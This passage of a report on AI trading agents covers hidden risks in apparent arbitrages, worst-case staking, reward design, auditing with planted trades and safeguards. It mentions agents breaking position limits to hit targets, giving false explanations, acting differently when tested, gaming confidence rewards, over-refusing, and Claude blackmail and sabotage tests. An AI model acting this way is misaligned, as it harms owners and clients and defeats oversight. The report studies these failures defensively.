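| Agent's estimate of *q* | Stake | Growth per trade if *q* is 0.1% | Growth per trade if *q* is 0.5% |
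|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | +0.66% | −0.26% |
| 0.5% | 49.5% | +0.42% | +0.15% |

An agent that overestimates the danger still gets 64% of the best possible growth, but if it underestimates the danger, its account shrinks even though the trade is profitable on average.

Thorp (2006), a mathematician who used Kelly's rule in blackjack and in markets, argues that estimates of investment returns are more likely to be too high than too low, and recommends staking less than the rule gives. An investor who stakes half the Kelly amount keeps three-quarters of the growth, and the chance of ever losing half the starting capital falls from 1/2 to 1/8. Those figures assume that prices never jump, but a missing risk usually causes a sudden loss. In the gold trade with *q* at 0.5%, half the stake keeps about 69% of the growth, and a failure costs 25% of the capital instead of 49.5%.

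A reader's calculation in the online discussion *kelly bet or update* gives another reason to stake a fraction. Suppose the agent estimates *q* at 0.1%, while the market price implies 0.99%, the probability at which the trade has no expected profit. If the agent thinks it and the market are equally likely to be right, it should use the average, 0.545%. The formula then gives a stake of 45%, half the 90% it gives for the agent's own estimate.

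Worst-case reasoning is a stricter approach. Instead of averaging, the agent considers a set of models and judges each choice by the model in which it does worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in 1989. If *C* is the set of probability models and *u* measures how good an outcome is, the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

min over *P* in *C* of E_P[*u*(*a*)].

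They proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a short list of conditions acts as if following this rule. One condition is that a person who likes two uncertain options equally likes a mixture of them at least as much. The theorem does not determine which models an agent should put in *C*, and the rule won't protect the agent from the missing risk if the model that includes it is left out.

*Distributional Robust Kelly Gambling* (2018) combines the two ideas by choosing the stake with the highest worst-case growth. For a trade with two outcomes, this means using the highest plausible *q*. If the agent thinks *q* in the gold trade could be as high as 0.9%, the stake falls to 9.1% of the account. The $1 million account could then put in only $91,000, which is too little to buy the bar, but a $5 million account could buy it.

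This caution need not reduce profits. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) tested several rules on 15 seasons at Tokyo Racecourse. A worst-case version of Kelly staked much less than the standard one and earned the highest returns. However, an agent facing an unusual arbitrage lacks the thousands of similar events that racing provides for estimating errors.

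### An agent that assumes the worst and asks for help

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case reasoning to an idealised agent that learns as it acts. The agent starts with a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It takes the likeliest models until together they cover more than a chosen share β of the probability.
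2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models.
3. It compares this reward with an estimate of what a *mentor*, a person or a program known to be safe, would achieve. If the mentor seems likely to do much better, or every plan has a worst case of zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 97% chance that the gold trade is sound, a 2% chance that a bank has a claim on the bar and a 1% chance that the certificate is forged. If β is 95%, the agent considers only the model in which the trade is sound, and buys. At 98% it also considers the bank's claim, and at 99% or more it considers the forgery too.

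Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's plan eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This holds for a very broad class of events, including disasters the designers never thought to describe.

The proof uses a second world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward afterwards. Everything the agent has seen fits both worlds equally well, so the second never loses probability relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the second world and avoids the event. Banks faced a similar problem with the council swaps. Until a council challenged a swap, the payments would have looked the same whether or not councils had the power to sign.

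The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / *w*,

where *w* is the probability that the agent originally gave to the second world. If *w* is 0.1%, keeping that chance below 1% requires β to be 99.999%.

Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem, because the calculation is intractable unless the list of models is very simple. The list must also include a correct model of the real world, and the proofs give no limit on how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The mentor can also cause the disaster, as the banks' lawyers would have done by approving the council swaps.

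Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out a weakness in guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's, which compare the agent with a mentor starting from whatever state the agent has reached. A trading agent that has lost all its money can still meet such a guarantee, because a mentor who also had no money would do no better from then on.

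Plaut and colleagues instead compare the two from the same starting point. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. The agent needs help because it has no way to tell which is which. Their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. They prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both fall towards zero.

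The proof assumes that lessons from one situation apply to similar ones. In finance, trades that look alike can differ in the one term that matters, as the two option boxes did. An agent that compared the boxes only by their payoffs would not have asked for help.

Small risks also add up over many trades. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) accounts for this kind of buildup by measuring success as the product of the chances of avoiding disaster at each step.

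### Investigate, trade, ask or decline

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is better under every model from one that is better only in the worst case. An agent comparing a trade with cash of a fixed value can take the trade if it is better under every model, and should decline if cash is better under every model. If the trade is better under some models and worse under others, cash is better in the worst case, but further investigation may settle which to choose.

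| What the agent has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A check could change the decision and is worth its cost | Investigate further |
| The trade is profitable even at the highest plausible *q* | Trade, with a stake based on that *q* |
| The doubt concerns the law, a ruinous loss or an unfamiliar kind of contract | Ask a person who knows the subject |
| The highest plausible *q* is above break-even, and no affordable check could lower it | Decline |

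Suppose a search for claims on the gold bar costs $300 and has a 30% chance of clearing the trade, which would then earn $1,960 on average. The search is worth 30% × $1,960 = $588, so the agent should pay for it. If the search cost $1,000, or couldn't be finished by the Friday deadline, the agent should decline the trade.

A small trade limits the loss but is a poor test of whether a larger one is safe, because an attacker can let the small one succeed.

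### What to tell a client

An advisory agent should not call the gold trade riskless or describe its profit as guaranteed. It could write:

> This trade should earn about $3,960 more than lending the money for six weeks. If the vault does not deliver the bar, you could lose all $396,000, and more if gold has risen. The auditor has confirmed that the bar is in the vault, but I have not confirmed that no bank has a claim on it. If none does, I would put the chance of failure at about 1 in 200, though this is a judgement, not a measured rate. If the chance is above 1 in 100, the trade loses money on average. I recommend having your lawyer check for claims before you pay, and letting the offer go if that cannot happen by Friday.

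The message to the client gives the possible loss in dollars beside the gain, and separates what the agent has checked from what it has not. It also lists what would change the recommendation. The agents in ScamWorld often left such doubts out of their messages.

If the client replies that the profit is too good to miss, the agent should repeat the warning at the same strength, because the client's enthusiasm isn't evidence about the bar. If the client provides a written release from the bank, the agent should lower its estimate and say why.

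### Would unlimited doubt stop all trading?

An agent can always imagine another missing risk, so one that takes every doubt seriously might never trade. *Who would invest only in the risk-free asset?* (2016) shows that, for a broad class of investors who reason from the worst case, one model in which no strategy is expected to make money is enough to keep all their money in the riskless asset. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

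The agent therefore needs a standard for admitting a model to the set. It could require each model to identify a specific way the trade could fail, such as a lender's claim, or to draw on a record of failures in similar trades. A single allowance covers all the risks the agent cannot name, as in the last row of the gold table. The same standard applies to not trading, because a bank deposit can also fail in ways its holder has not considered.

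With a limited set of models, doubt widens the range of prices at which the agent does nothing. The same paper cites a 1992 result of this kind by Dow and Werlang. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the agent puts the chance between 40% and 50%. It buys below 40 cents, sells above 50 cents and does nothing in between, and more evidence narrows that range.

Doubt matters only if it could change the decision. The named risks in the gold trade add up to 0.3% after the checks, so the allowance for unnamed risks would have to exceed about 0.7% to make the trade unprofitable. Anyone who wants the agent to decline because of unnamed risks should have to justify an allowance that high.

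## Training agents to look for the missing risk

Some agents in KellyBench wrote code to size their bets and then never used it. An agent may likewise know how to check a trade that looks riskless but not do it, so its developers may want to train it to check routinely. Rewarding profit over a short period favours trades that hide a large loss.

### Why profit is a misleading reward

Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month but has a 1.5% chance each month of losing everything. Its expected monthly return is

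98.5% × 1% − 1.5% × 100% ≈ −0.5%.

The chance of five years without a failure is 0.985⁶⁰, or about 40%. A trader who avoids failure for that long has turned $100 into $182 without a losing month. If a developer tries 1,000 such strategies, about 400 will have perfect records and will look better than any sound strategy that sometimes loses.

*Reinforcement learning* makes comparisons like this many thousands of times. A system tries different actions, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes the actions with higher rewards more likely. If the training data come from five years in which the strategy never failed, every purchase earns a reward.

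Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, used this method on a small language model that rates 14 large US stocks and funds from "strong sell" to "strong buy". They worked out the correct rating from what the price did over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, divided by its volatility. The agent's reward depends on how close its rating comes:

| Agent's rating | Correct rating: strong buy | Correct rating: hold | Correct rating: strong sell |
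|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | 1.00 | −1.25 | −2.00 |
| Hold | −1.50 | 1.00 | −1.50 |
| Strong sell | −2.25 | −1.25 | 1.00 |

Xiao and colleagues say they meant to penalize a mistaken "strong buy" most, but in their published figures the penalty for a mistaken "strong sell" is larger. Other parts of the reward cover the layout of the agent's report and whether its opinions come with a quotation and a source. Nothing in the reward concerns counterparties, settlement or law. The penalty for losing the whole investment is no larger than for an ordinary sharp fall, and an agent that stays out loses 1.5 points if the price then rises strongly. An answer without one of the five ratings also loses 1.5 points, so an agent would be penalized for asking for a lawyer's opinion instead. Dividing by volatility doesn't help, because an investment with a flawless record has almost no volatility.

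The training method adds a problem of its own. It generates several answers to the same question and scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards.

Suppose half the answers buy and half decline, and declining always gains 0. If buying gains 1, the advantages are +1 for buying and −1 for declining. If buying loses 100, they are −1 for buying and +1 for declining, the same size as before even though the loss is 100 times the gain. Over 1,000 months of the strategy above, about 985 updates would favour buying and 15 would favour declining, even though buying loses money on average.

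Trading-R1 has little opportunity to take on hidden risks of this kind, because it rates only large, heavily traded shares and funds. The danger is greater if a developer uses a similar reward for options or prediction-market contracts. Xiao and colleagues tested Trading-R1 on three months of 2024, which is too short to reveal a rare loss. They advise against relying on it when the stakes are high. *Trade-R1* (2026) criticises their approach for relying largely on outcomes, and proposes checking the agent's reasoning as well as its profit.

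Researchers have suggested or tried several alternatives, but seem to have tested only one of those below on real market data:

| Method | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Practice markets with hidden faults | Simulated shops and used-car sales |
| Weighting the worst outcomes | Hedging of S&P 500 options, using historical prices |
| Scoring stated probabilities | Language models answering questions with known answers |
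| Rewarding the choice to ask or decline | Mathematical proofs about idealised agents |
| Teaching reasons | Claude models facing fictional ethical dilemmas |

### Practice markets with hidden faults

A developer could build a simulated market in which some apparent arbitrages are sound and others fail because of a counterparty, a rule, a law or a model error. Matched pairs would be especially useful. For example, to distinguish a box spread built from European options from the same spread built from American options, the agent would have to learn to check the exercise terms.

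The reward would be each trade's final payoff, including the whole loss if it fails, minus trading costs. Developers often neglect these costs. Xia and colleagues found explicit transaction costs in only 47 of 80 studies of trading systems. An agent trained without them will learn to chase gaps that cost more to trade than they pay.

Faulty trades also have to be common enough to learn from. If 1.5% of practice trades fail, a batch of 100 has a 22% chance of containing no failure at all. The developer could make half of them faulty, but the agent would then expect a fault half the time. Bayes's rule gives a correction:

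real odds of a fault = agent's odds × (real base odds / training base odds).

Suppose the trained agent puts the chance of a fault at 60%, or odds of 1.5. If 1.5% of real trades are faulty, the corrected odds are 1.5 × (0.015 / 0.985) = 0.023, or a chance of about 2.2%. A trade that gains 1% or loses everything is still a bad bet at that probability. The correction assumes that faulty practice trades resemble real faulty trades and that somebody knows the real fault rate, which is rarely the case for unusual trades.

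Nobody seems to have trained an agent on apparent arbitrages in this way. The nearest published experiment is about shops and used cars.

### Agent Bazaar

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) introduces two simulated markets for training agents on their effect on the whole market as well as their own profit.

In the first, called The Crash, five firms sell the same product to 50 customers. Each unit costs a firm $1, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. Agents tended to undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. In one version, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, compared with 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

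In the second, The Lemon Market, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers. One dishonest trader controls several sellers and describes poor cars as better ones. When bad reviews push a seller's reputation below 0.3, the trader replaces that seller with a new identity whose reputation starts at 0.8. A poor car is worth $5,000, so a buyer who pays $30,000 for one loses $25,000. The missing risk is that the same person controls sellers who look independent.

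Karten and colleagues first tried instructions alone, telling buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality and to consider the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. With six dishonest sellers, these instructions cut the dishonest trader's share of sales revenue by roughly 30%.

They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. The buyer's reward was

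0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × gain from purchases + 0.3 × health of the market.

Training became harder as the agent improved. The number of dishonest sellers rose from three to about seven, and in The Crash the agent faced more competitors that were not instructed to keep prices above cost.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of dishonest sellers | 88% | 92% |
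| Stability of The Crash, from 0 to 1 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Survival of competitors without the instruction | 0% | 68% |
| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The trained model's overall score was the highest of 20 language models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT-5.4 at 0.38, both since superseded. But it had trained in the same two markets that produced the scores. The improvement in detection is also less certain than the improvement in stability, because the detection rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, though it stayed that high while the number of dishonest sellers more than doubled.

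Customers may have paid for the stability, since prices in The Crash settled near $2, twice the cost of the product. The score's "welfare" component measures only how many firms survive, so a trading agent scored this way might learn to protect other traders' profits.

Karten and colleagues point out that their markets have no order books and that the agent's opponents did not learn during training. Real fraudsters would adapt, as the attackers on Ethereum did.

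### Weighting the worst outcomes

Unlike value-at-risk, the measure UBS used, *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) reflects the size of the worst losses, because it is the average result in the worst cases. For a profit *Z* and a worst share α of outcomes, it is

CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(η − *Z*, 0)] / α }.

The best η is the cut-off for the worst cases, and the second term subtracts the average shortfall below it. For the worst 5% of months in the strategy above, η is 1%. A total loss falls 101 percentage points short of that, so

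CVaR = 1% − (1.5% × 101%) / 5% = −29.3%.

An agent trained to maximise CVaR would avoid this strategy if it knew the true probabilities. But if it trained on five years without a loss, even the worst 5% of months would show a gain of 1%, so CVaR would be +1%.

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a dealer that holds clients' options and hedges them by trading the S&P 500 index. The standard method, *delta hedging*, cancels the position's exposure to small moves in the index each day. Their agent could hedge more or less than that, and they trained it to improve the average of its worst 5% of 40-day results. The training used prices from 1996 to 2017, and the test used prices from 2018 to August 2023.

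Its average loss in those worst cases was 3.1% smaller than with delta hedging. The loss was 8.9% smaller in volatile falling markets but 7% to 10% larger in rising ones. All the test results come from one historical period, and the more conservative of Chen and colleagues' two confidence intervals includes zero improvement.

They also trained the same agent on different data:

| Training data | Average loss in the worst 5%, compared with delta hedging |
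|---|---|
| Historical index and option prices | 3.3% smaller |
| Historical index prices, options valued by a formula | 1.9% smaller |
| Simulated prices with changing volatility | 1.1% smaller |
| Simulated prices with constant volatility | 1.0% larger |

The first row uses three of the five training runs behind the 3.1% figure. The agent learned little about crashes from a simulator that contained none. Similarly, an agent trained where every counterparty pays will not learn to check which ones might default, no matter how heavily its reward weights the worst outcomes.

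Developers can apply the same objective to language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of a model's responses. But the worst responses may be rare, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary sampling can then provide very little training signal.

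Whether an agent speculates can also depend on α, the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) found that hedging agents began to speculate when α was large. At 90%, for example, CVaR is close to an ordinary average, so a gamble that usually pays can improve it. Agents trained with a smaller α did not speculate. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) likewise found no speculation when α was 5%.

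### Scoring the agent's stated probability

An agent could also state the probability that a trade has a missing risk and receive a score once the answer is known. A *proper scoring rule* is one under which the agent does best, on average, by stating the true probability. If the agent states *q*, and *a* is 1 when there is a missing risk and 0 when there isn't, two common penalties are

Brier: (*q* − *a*)²

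Logarithmic: −ln(*q*) if *a* = 1, and −ln(1 − *q*) if *a* = 0.

With a true probability *p*, the average Brier penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is smallest at *q* = *p*. Suppose 2% of a certain kind of trade have a missing risk:

| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
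| 2% | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.149 |

The Brier rule barely penalizes an agent for estimating a 0% chance of loss when the true chance is 2%, but if a trade either gains 1% or loses everything, that error makes a bad bet look riskless. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more heavily, so it is better suited to apparent arbitrages.

Training that also rewards correct answers needs more care in the choice of confidence penalty. *Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a logarithmic penalty could instead reward deliberate wrong answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and says so, its average reward under the logarithmic penalty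 is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and state a confidence of zero, which gets 0. With the Brier penalty, the honest attempt averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, while the deliberate wrong answer still gets 0.

An agent judging a trade that somebody else set up can't use this trick, because it doesn't control whether the fault exists, but it might find other tricks. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploited some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

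A larger difficulty is knowing the right answer, because a profitable trade may still have had a missing risk that happened not to matter. The council swaps paid out for years, and a developer who scored them in 1987 would have taught the agent that they were sound. The method therefore works best on practice trades whose faults the developer already knows.

### Rewarding the choice to ask or decline

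*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward which only marks answers right or wrong encourages models to guess when they are unsure. A trading agent needs to be able to earn a reasonable score without trading.

Suppose a practice trade gains $1,000 if it is sound and loses $100,000 if it is faulty. Declining earns nothing. For $200, the agent can ask an expert who always finds the fault. If *q* is the chance of a fault, the average rewards are

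trade: $1,000 × (1 − *q*) − $100,000 × *q*

ask: $1,000 × (1 − *q*) − $200.

The agent does best by trading when *q* is below 0.2%, asking when it is between 0.2% and 80%, and declining when it is above 80%. If asking were free, the agent would ask about almost everything and wear out the people who answer. It would never ask if asking cost more than about $990.

If the expert in training never missed a fault, the agent would learn to rely on people too much. If the expert misses half of the faults, the agent should decline whenever *q* is above about 1.6%. Practice markets should include experts who miss faults, as the lawyers who approved the council swaps did.

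### Teaching the reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training an AI system on good behaviour with training it on the reasons for that behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, several kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it still blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by doing so. Training amounts are given in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words.

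| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice resembled the test much less than the other examples did, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about an AI's own temptations, and gave better results on a broader assessment of behaviour. The quality of the explanations also mattered, as misconduct rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's published principles.

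A developer could prepare similar advice about trades. The rule "do not sell boxes of American options" covers one trade, but the reason for it, that one leg may settle before the others, also applies to a pair of prediction-market bets. Training examples could show a client asking about a bargain and an adviser explaining who might be paying for it, what would have to go right and what to check.

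This is a proposal, and the analogy with Anthropic's experiment is imperfect. Claude presumably already knew that blackmail was wrong, while an agent may not know that a contract is unlawful. Teaching reasons seems more likely to help agents like those in ScamWorld, which recognised the danger and paid anyway. An agent's written reasons are also weak evidence that it has learned them. Ren and colleagues warn that a trading agent's explanation can differ from the process that produced the trade.

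### How the training could fail

An agent could learn to refuse anything that looks like an arbitrage. If 90 of 100 practice trades are faulty, an agent that declines them all is right 90% of the time. Agent Bazaar gives some reason to worry about this, because its buyer's rate of buying from honest sellers was only 17% to 33% during training. But buyers could buy at most one car a round, which may explain part of the low rate. To discourage blanket refusal, a developer can include plenty of sound trades, reward the agent for taking them, and use the word "arbitrage" equally often for sound and faulty trades.

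An agent could learn to recite famous failures without recognising new ones. It might explain the Hammersmith case perfectly and still agree to an unlawful onion contract. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar worry when they trained Claude on documents about its principles. They found that versions which recalled the documents better also behaved better, so the training had taught more than recitation.

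The reward for Trading-R0, the forerunner of Trading-R1, strictly checked the structure of the model's reasoning, but the model sometimes produced well-organised reports whose analysis was nonsensical or missing. An agent rewarded for answering a list of questions about every trade might likewise answer them all without any real analysis. Changing the names, dates and countries in practice trades would make memorised answers less useful, and the reward should depend on whether the agent found the actual fault.

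The third danger is that agents abandon caution when the owner demands a high return. In EconSafeBench, agents that had respected a position limit broke it once no permitted trade could reach their target. Practice trades should therefore include targets that no permitted trade can reach, and agents should earn the highest reward for missing the target and telling the owner why. Training should also vary the agent's instructions and tools. Most of Claude 4's safety training was conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions sped up improvement, even though the tasks never required the tools.

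Later training could also undo the caution. In Anthropic's experiments the benefits lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model that is later rewarded for cheating. A firm that taught an agent to look for missing risks and then trained it on monthly profit would be encouraging it to cheat.

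## Auditing agents for this caution

A developer who has trained an agent to look for missing risks still has to check whether it does. A run of profits cannot show this, so an auditor needs to plant test trades, some with a hidden fault and some without.

### Matched pairs

For the gold bar, an auditor could prepare two files with the same price, seller, vault and delivery dates. The public register shows a bank's claim on the bar in the first file and no claim in the second. The agent should decline the first trade or ask a lawyer about it, and accept the second.

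If the agent treats the two files differently, the claim is the likely reason, because nothing else differs. If it declines both, it may be refusing anything unusual. The auditor should present the files in separate sessions with no shared memory, so that the agent can't find the fault by comparing them. A third file, in which the bank has released its claim, would reveal an agent that refuses whenever a claim is mentioned.

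Suppose the auditor runs 100 pairs, where a sound trade gains $1,000 and a faulty one loses $100,000. The last column of the table applies each agent's error rates to 10,000 real offers, of which 2% are faulty.

| Agent | Faulty trades accepted | Sound trades refused | Correct decisions out of 200 | Profit on 10,000 real offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | −$10.2m |
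| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| Cautious | 1 | 20 | 179 | +$7.6m |
| Bold | 12 | 4 | 184 | +$7.0m |

The cautious agent accepts 7,840 of the 9,800 sound offers and 2 of the 200 faulty ones, so it earns $7.84 million and loses $0.2 million. The bold agent makes more correct decisions but less money, because a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal. If only 0.5% of real offers were faulty, the bold agent would make $9.0 million and the cautious agent $7.9 million. Since nobody knows the real share of faulty offers, the auditor should report missed faults and needless refusals separately.

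A stricter score counts only the pairs in which both decisions are correct. An agent that always accepts or always refuses gets zero. One that refuses at random with probability *d* gets *d* × (1 − *d*) of the pairs right on average, which is at most 25%.

### Why 299 clean results

The cautious agent missed one fault in 100, but that result is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 4.7%. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs enough faulty trades that an agent with a 1% failure rate would probably have missed at least one. If the agent misses none of *n* faulty trades, the condition is

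0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The auditor therefore needs 299 faulty trades without a miss. The sound trade paired with each faulty one doesn't count towards this number, so the full test has 598 trades. A single miss raises the requirement to 473 faulty trades, and a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 faulty trades without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Suppose the auditor writes only 30 different stories and makes ten versions of each by changing the names and prices. If the agent treats all versions of a story alike, the test has only 30 independent results, and a clean record shows only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The claim also applies only to the version of the agent tested. Suppliers can update a language model without notice, and a firm that changes the agent's instructions or tools should test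 it again.

### Agents that recognise a test

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, mentions evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real use. An agent might recognise a planted trade because the vault has no website, or because it sees ten riskless offers in an afternoon when it normally sees one a month.

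Auditors can make the trades less conspicuous by putting them in the agent's ordinary data feed and blocking any order after the agent sends it. They should not post false offers on a real exchange, where other traders might accept them.

Auditors can use the agent's logs to check whether the disguise worked. If the agent opens the contract terms for 95% of planted trades but only 40% of similar real ones, its test score is a poor guide to its real trading, whether or not it has recognised the test.

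AI systems that monitor other agents can also depend on clues that would be missing in practice. Ren and colleagues describe Luo and colleagues' simulation *ReguSim* (2026), in which language models watching for misconduct relied partly on names that revealed each trading agent's role. Removing the names cut the models' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 to 18 points.

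### Faults the auditor has not imagined

Even 299 clean results are evidence only about the kinds of fault the test includes. Bankers writing such a test in 1986 would probably have left out whether a council had the legal power to sign a swap, because nobody had yet questioned it.

A developer can estimate how an agent would handle an unfamiliar fault by keeping a whole category of faults out of its training. Suppose an agent trained on counterparty and settlement faults catches 96% of those but only 60% of legal faults, which were left out of its training. The 60% is a better estimate of how often it would catch a fault nobody has thought of, but it is still optimistic because the auditor had at least thought of legal faults.

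Auditors can also estimate how many faults they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams separately list ways a trade could fail. One lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 30 are probably about half of all the faults there are:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The teams have found 50 different faults between them, which suggests they have missed about 10 more. The estimate is too low if both teams have the same blind spots, as banks and their lawyers did over the council swaps.

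### Records that let a reviewer reconstruct a decision

After a loss, a reviewer needs to establish what the agent knew, why it traded and who allowed it. The November 2026 survey by Ren and colleagues lists ten signals that a firm should record for this purpose. The table ranks them by how often the surveyed studies recorded them, most frequent first, and shows how each applies to the gold trade.

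| Signal | In the gold trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's statement that the chance of failure was 0.5% |
| Time-stamped inputs | The list of bars in the vault, with its source and arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | The language model, instructions and settings in use |
| Messages between agents | A research agent's report that no bank had a claim |
| Evaluation over time | How often earlier trades rated at 0.5% had failed |
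| State and memory | A stored belief that the vault was sound, and the trades that relied on it |
| Order linked to intent | The purchase order, tied to its purpose and the limits it had to meet |
| Human intervention | The owner's approval, or a lawyer's objection |
| External records | The vault's own confirmation of who holds the bar |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent buys again when given the same documents |

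Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as a financial auditor would. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence rank lowest, followed by internal logs, then tests that rerun or stress the agent, then inspection of the language model's internal workings. Outside confirmation, such as broker or exchange records, ranks highest.

One survey lists five elements as necessary to reconstruct an agent's decision: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies it covers records all five, and the closest record three. This finding is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. The survey also covers published research, so some firms may keep better records of their own agents.

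Auditors should review losing trades and a sample of profitable ones, especially those the agent called riskless. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), Na and colleagues deliberately corrupted trading agents' decisions, and the median loss was zero. A reviewer who looked only at losing trades would have missed many of the bad decisions.

Records must also stay intact long enough for a missing risk to show up. US brokers that keep electronic records must store them in a form nobody can alter, or keep a trail that lets them recreate the originals. These rules cover the firm's books but may not cover an agent's prompts or memory. The European Union's AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but algorithmic trading is not on its high-risk list. Six months would also be too short for many missing risks. The banks that signed swaps with Venice waited 16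 years to learn whether the contracts were valid.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

An agent's explanation can be deliberately false, as in the experiment with the insider tip, or wrong without any deception. AlMarri and colleagues (2025, included in the survey by Ren and colleagues) asked language models which inputs mattered in financial classification tasks. The models' answers did not match the inputs that had driven their decisions.

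Missing risks are also hard to audit for because even an accurate explanation covers only what the agent considered. Supporters of the council swaps could have given honest, detailed reasons for every trade without mentioning the councils' legal capacity to make it.

A reviewer can test an agent's explanation by rerunning the decision with one document changed. Suppose the agent declined the gold trade and gave the bank's claim as its reason. The reviewer removes the claim from the file and runs the agent 20 times. If the agent still declines in 19 runs, the claim was probably not the main reason.

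The reviewer needs many runs because agents do not always make the same decision on the same input. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reran agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. According to Ren and colleagues, the most advanced language models repeated their decisions 50% to 96% of the time. Smaller models almost always repeated theirs but were only 20% to 42% accurate, so consistency does not show that a decision was right.

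Trading agents may produce too many decisions for people to read, so Ren and colleagues propose that a second AI system draft the reviews. It would have read-only access to the records, run on a different family of language model from the trading agent, and cite a record for every finding. A person would then check the cited records and sign off. Nobody has tested this design. Ren and colleagues suggest testing it by planting known faults, then counting how many of the affected decisions the review finds and how many unaffected ones it wrongly flags. Matched pairs measure the same two kinds of error.

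### What safeguards options agents have

Wang and Saxena's October 2026 measurement gives the best picture of the controls around agents that people can already use. They used code and documentation to score 26 systems: eight broker interfaces, two academic designs and 16 open-source projects. They gave a safeguard full credit only if something outside the language model enforced it, such as software or a broker's policy.

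| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can execute with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the language model | 10 of 22 |
| Have monitoring with a kill switch outside the language model | 5 of 22 |
| Calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before the trade | 4 of 22 |
| Fully handle early exercise of options they have sold | 0 of 26 |
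| Check market data against an independent source | 0 of 26 |

The last five rows count only safeguards that the systems fully enforce, and the figures out of 22 exclude systems that cannot place orders. A *kill switch* is a control that immediately stops an agent from trading.

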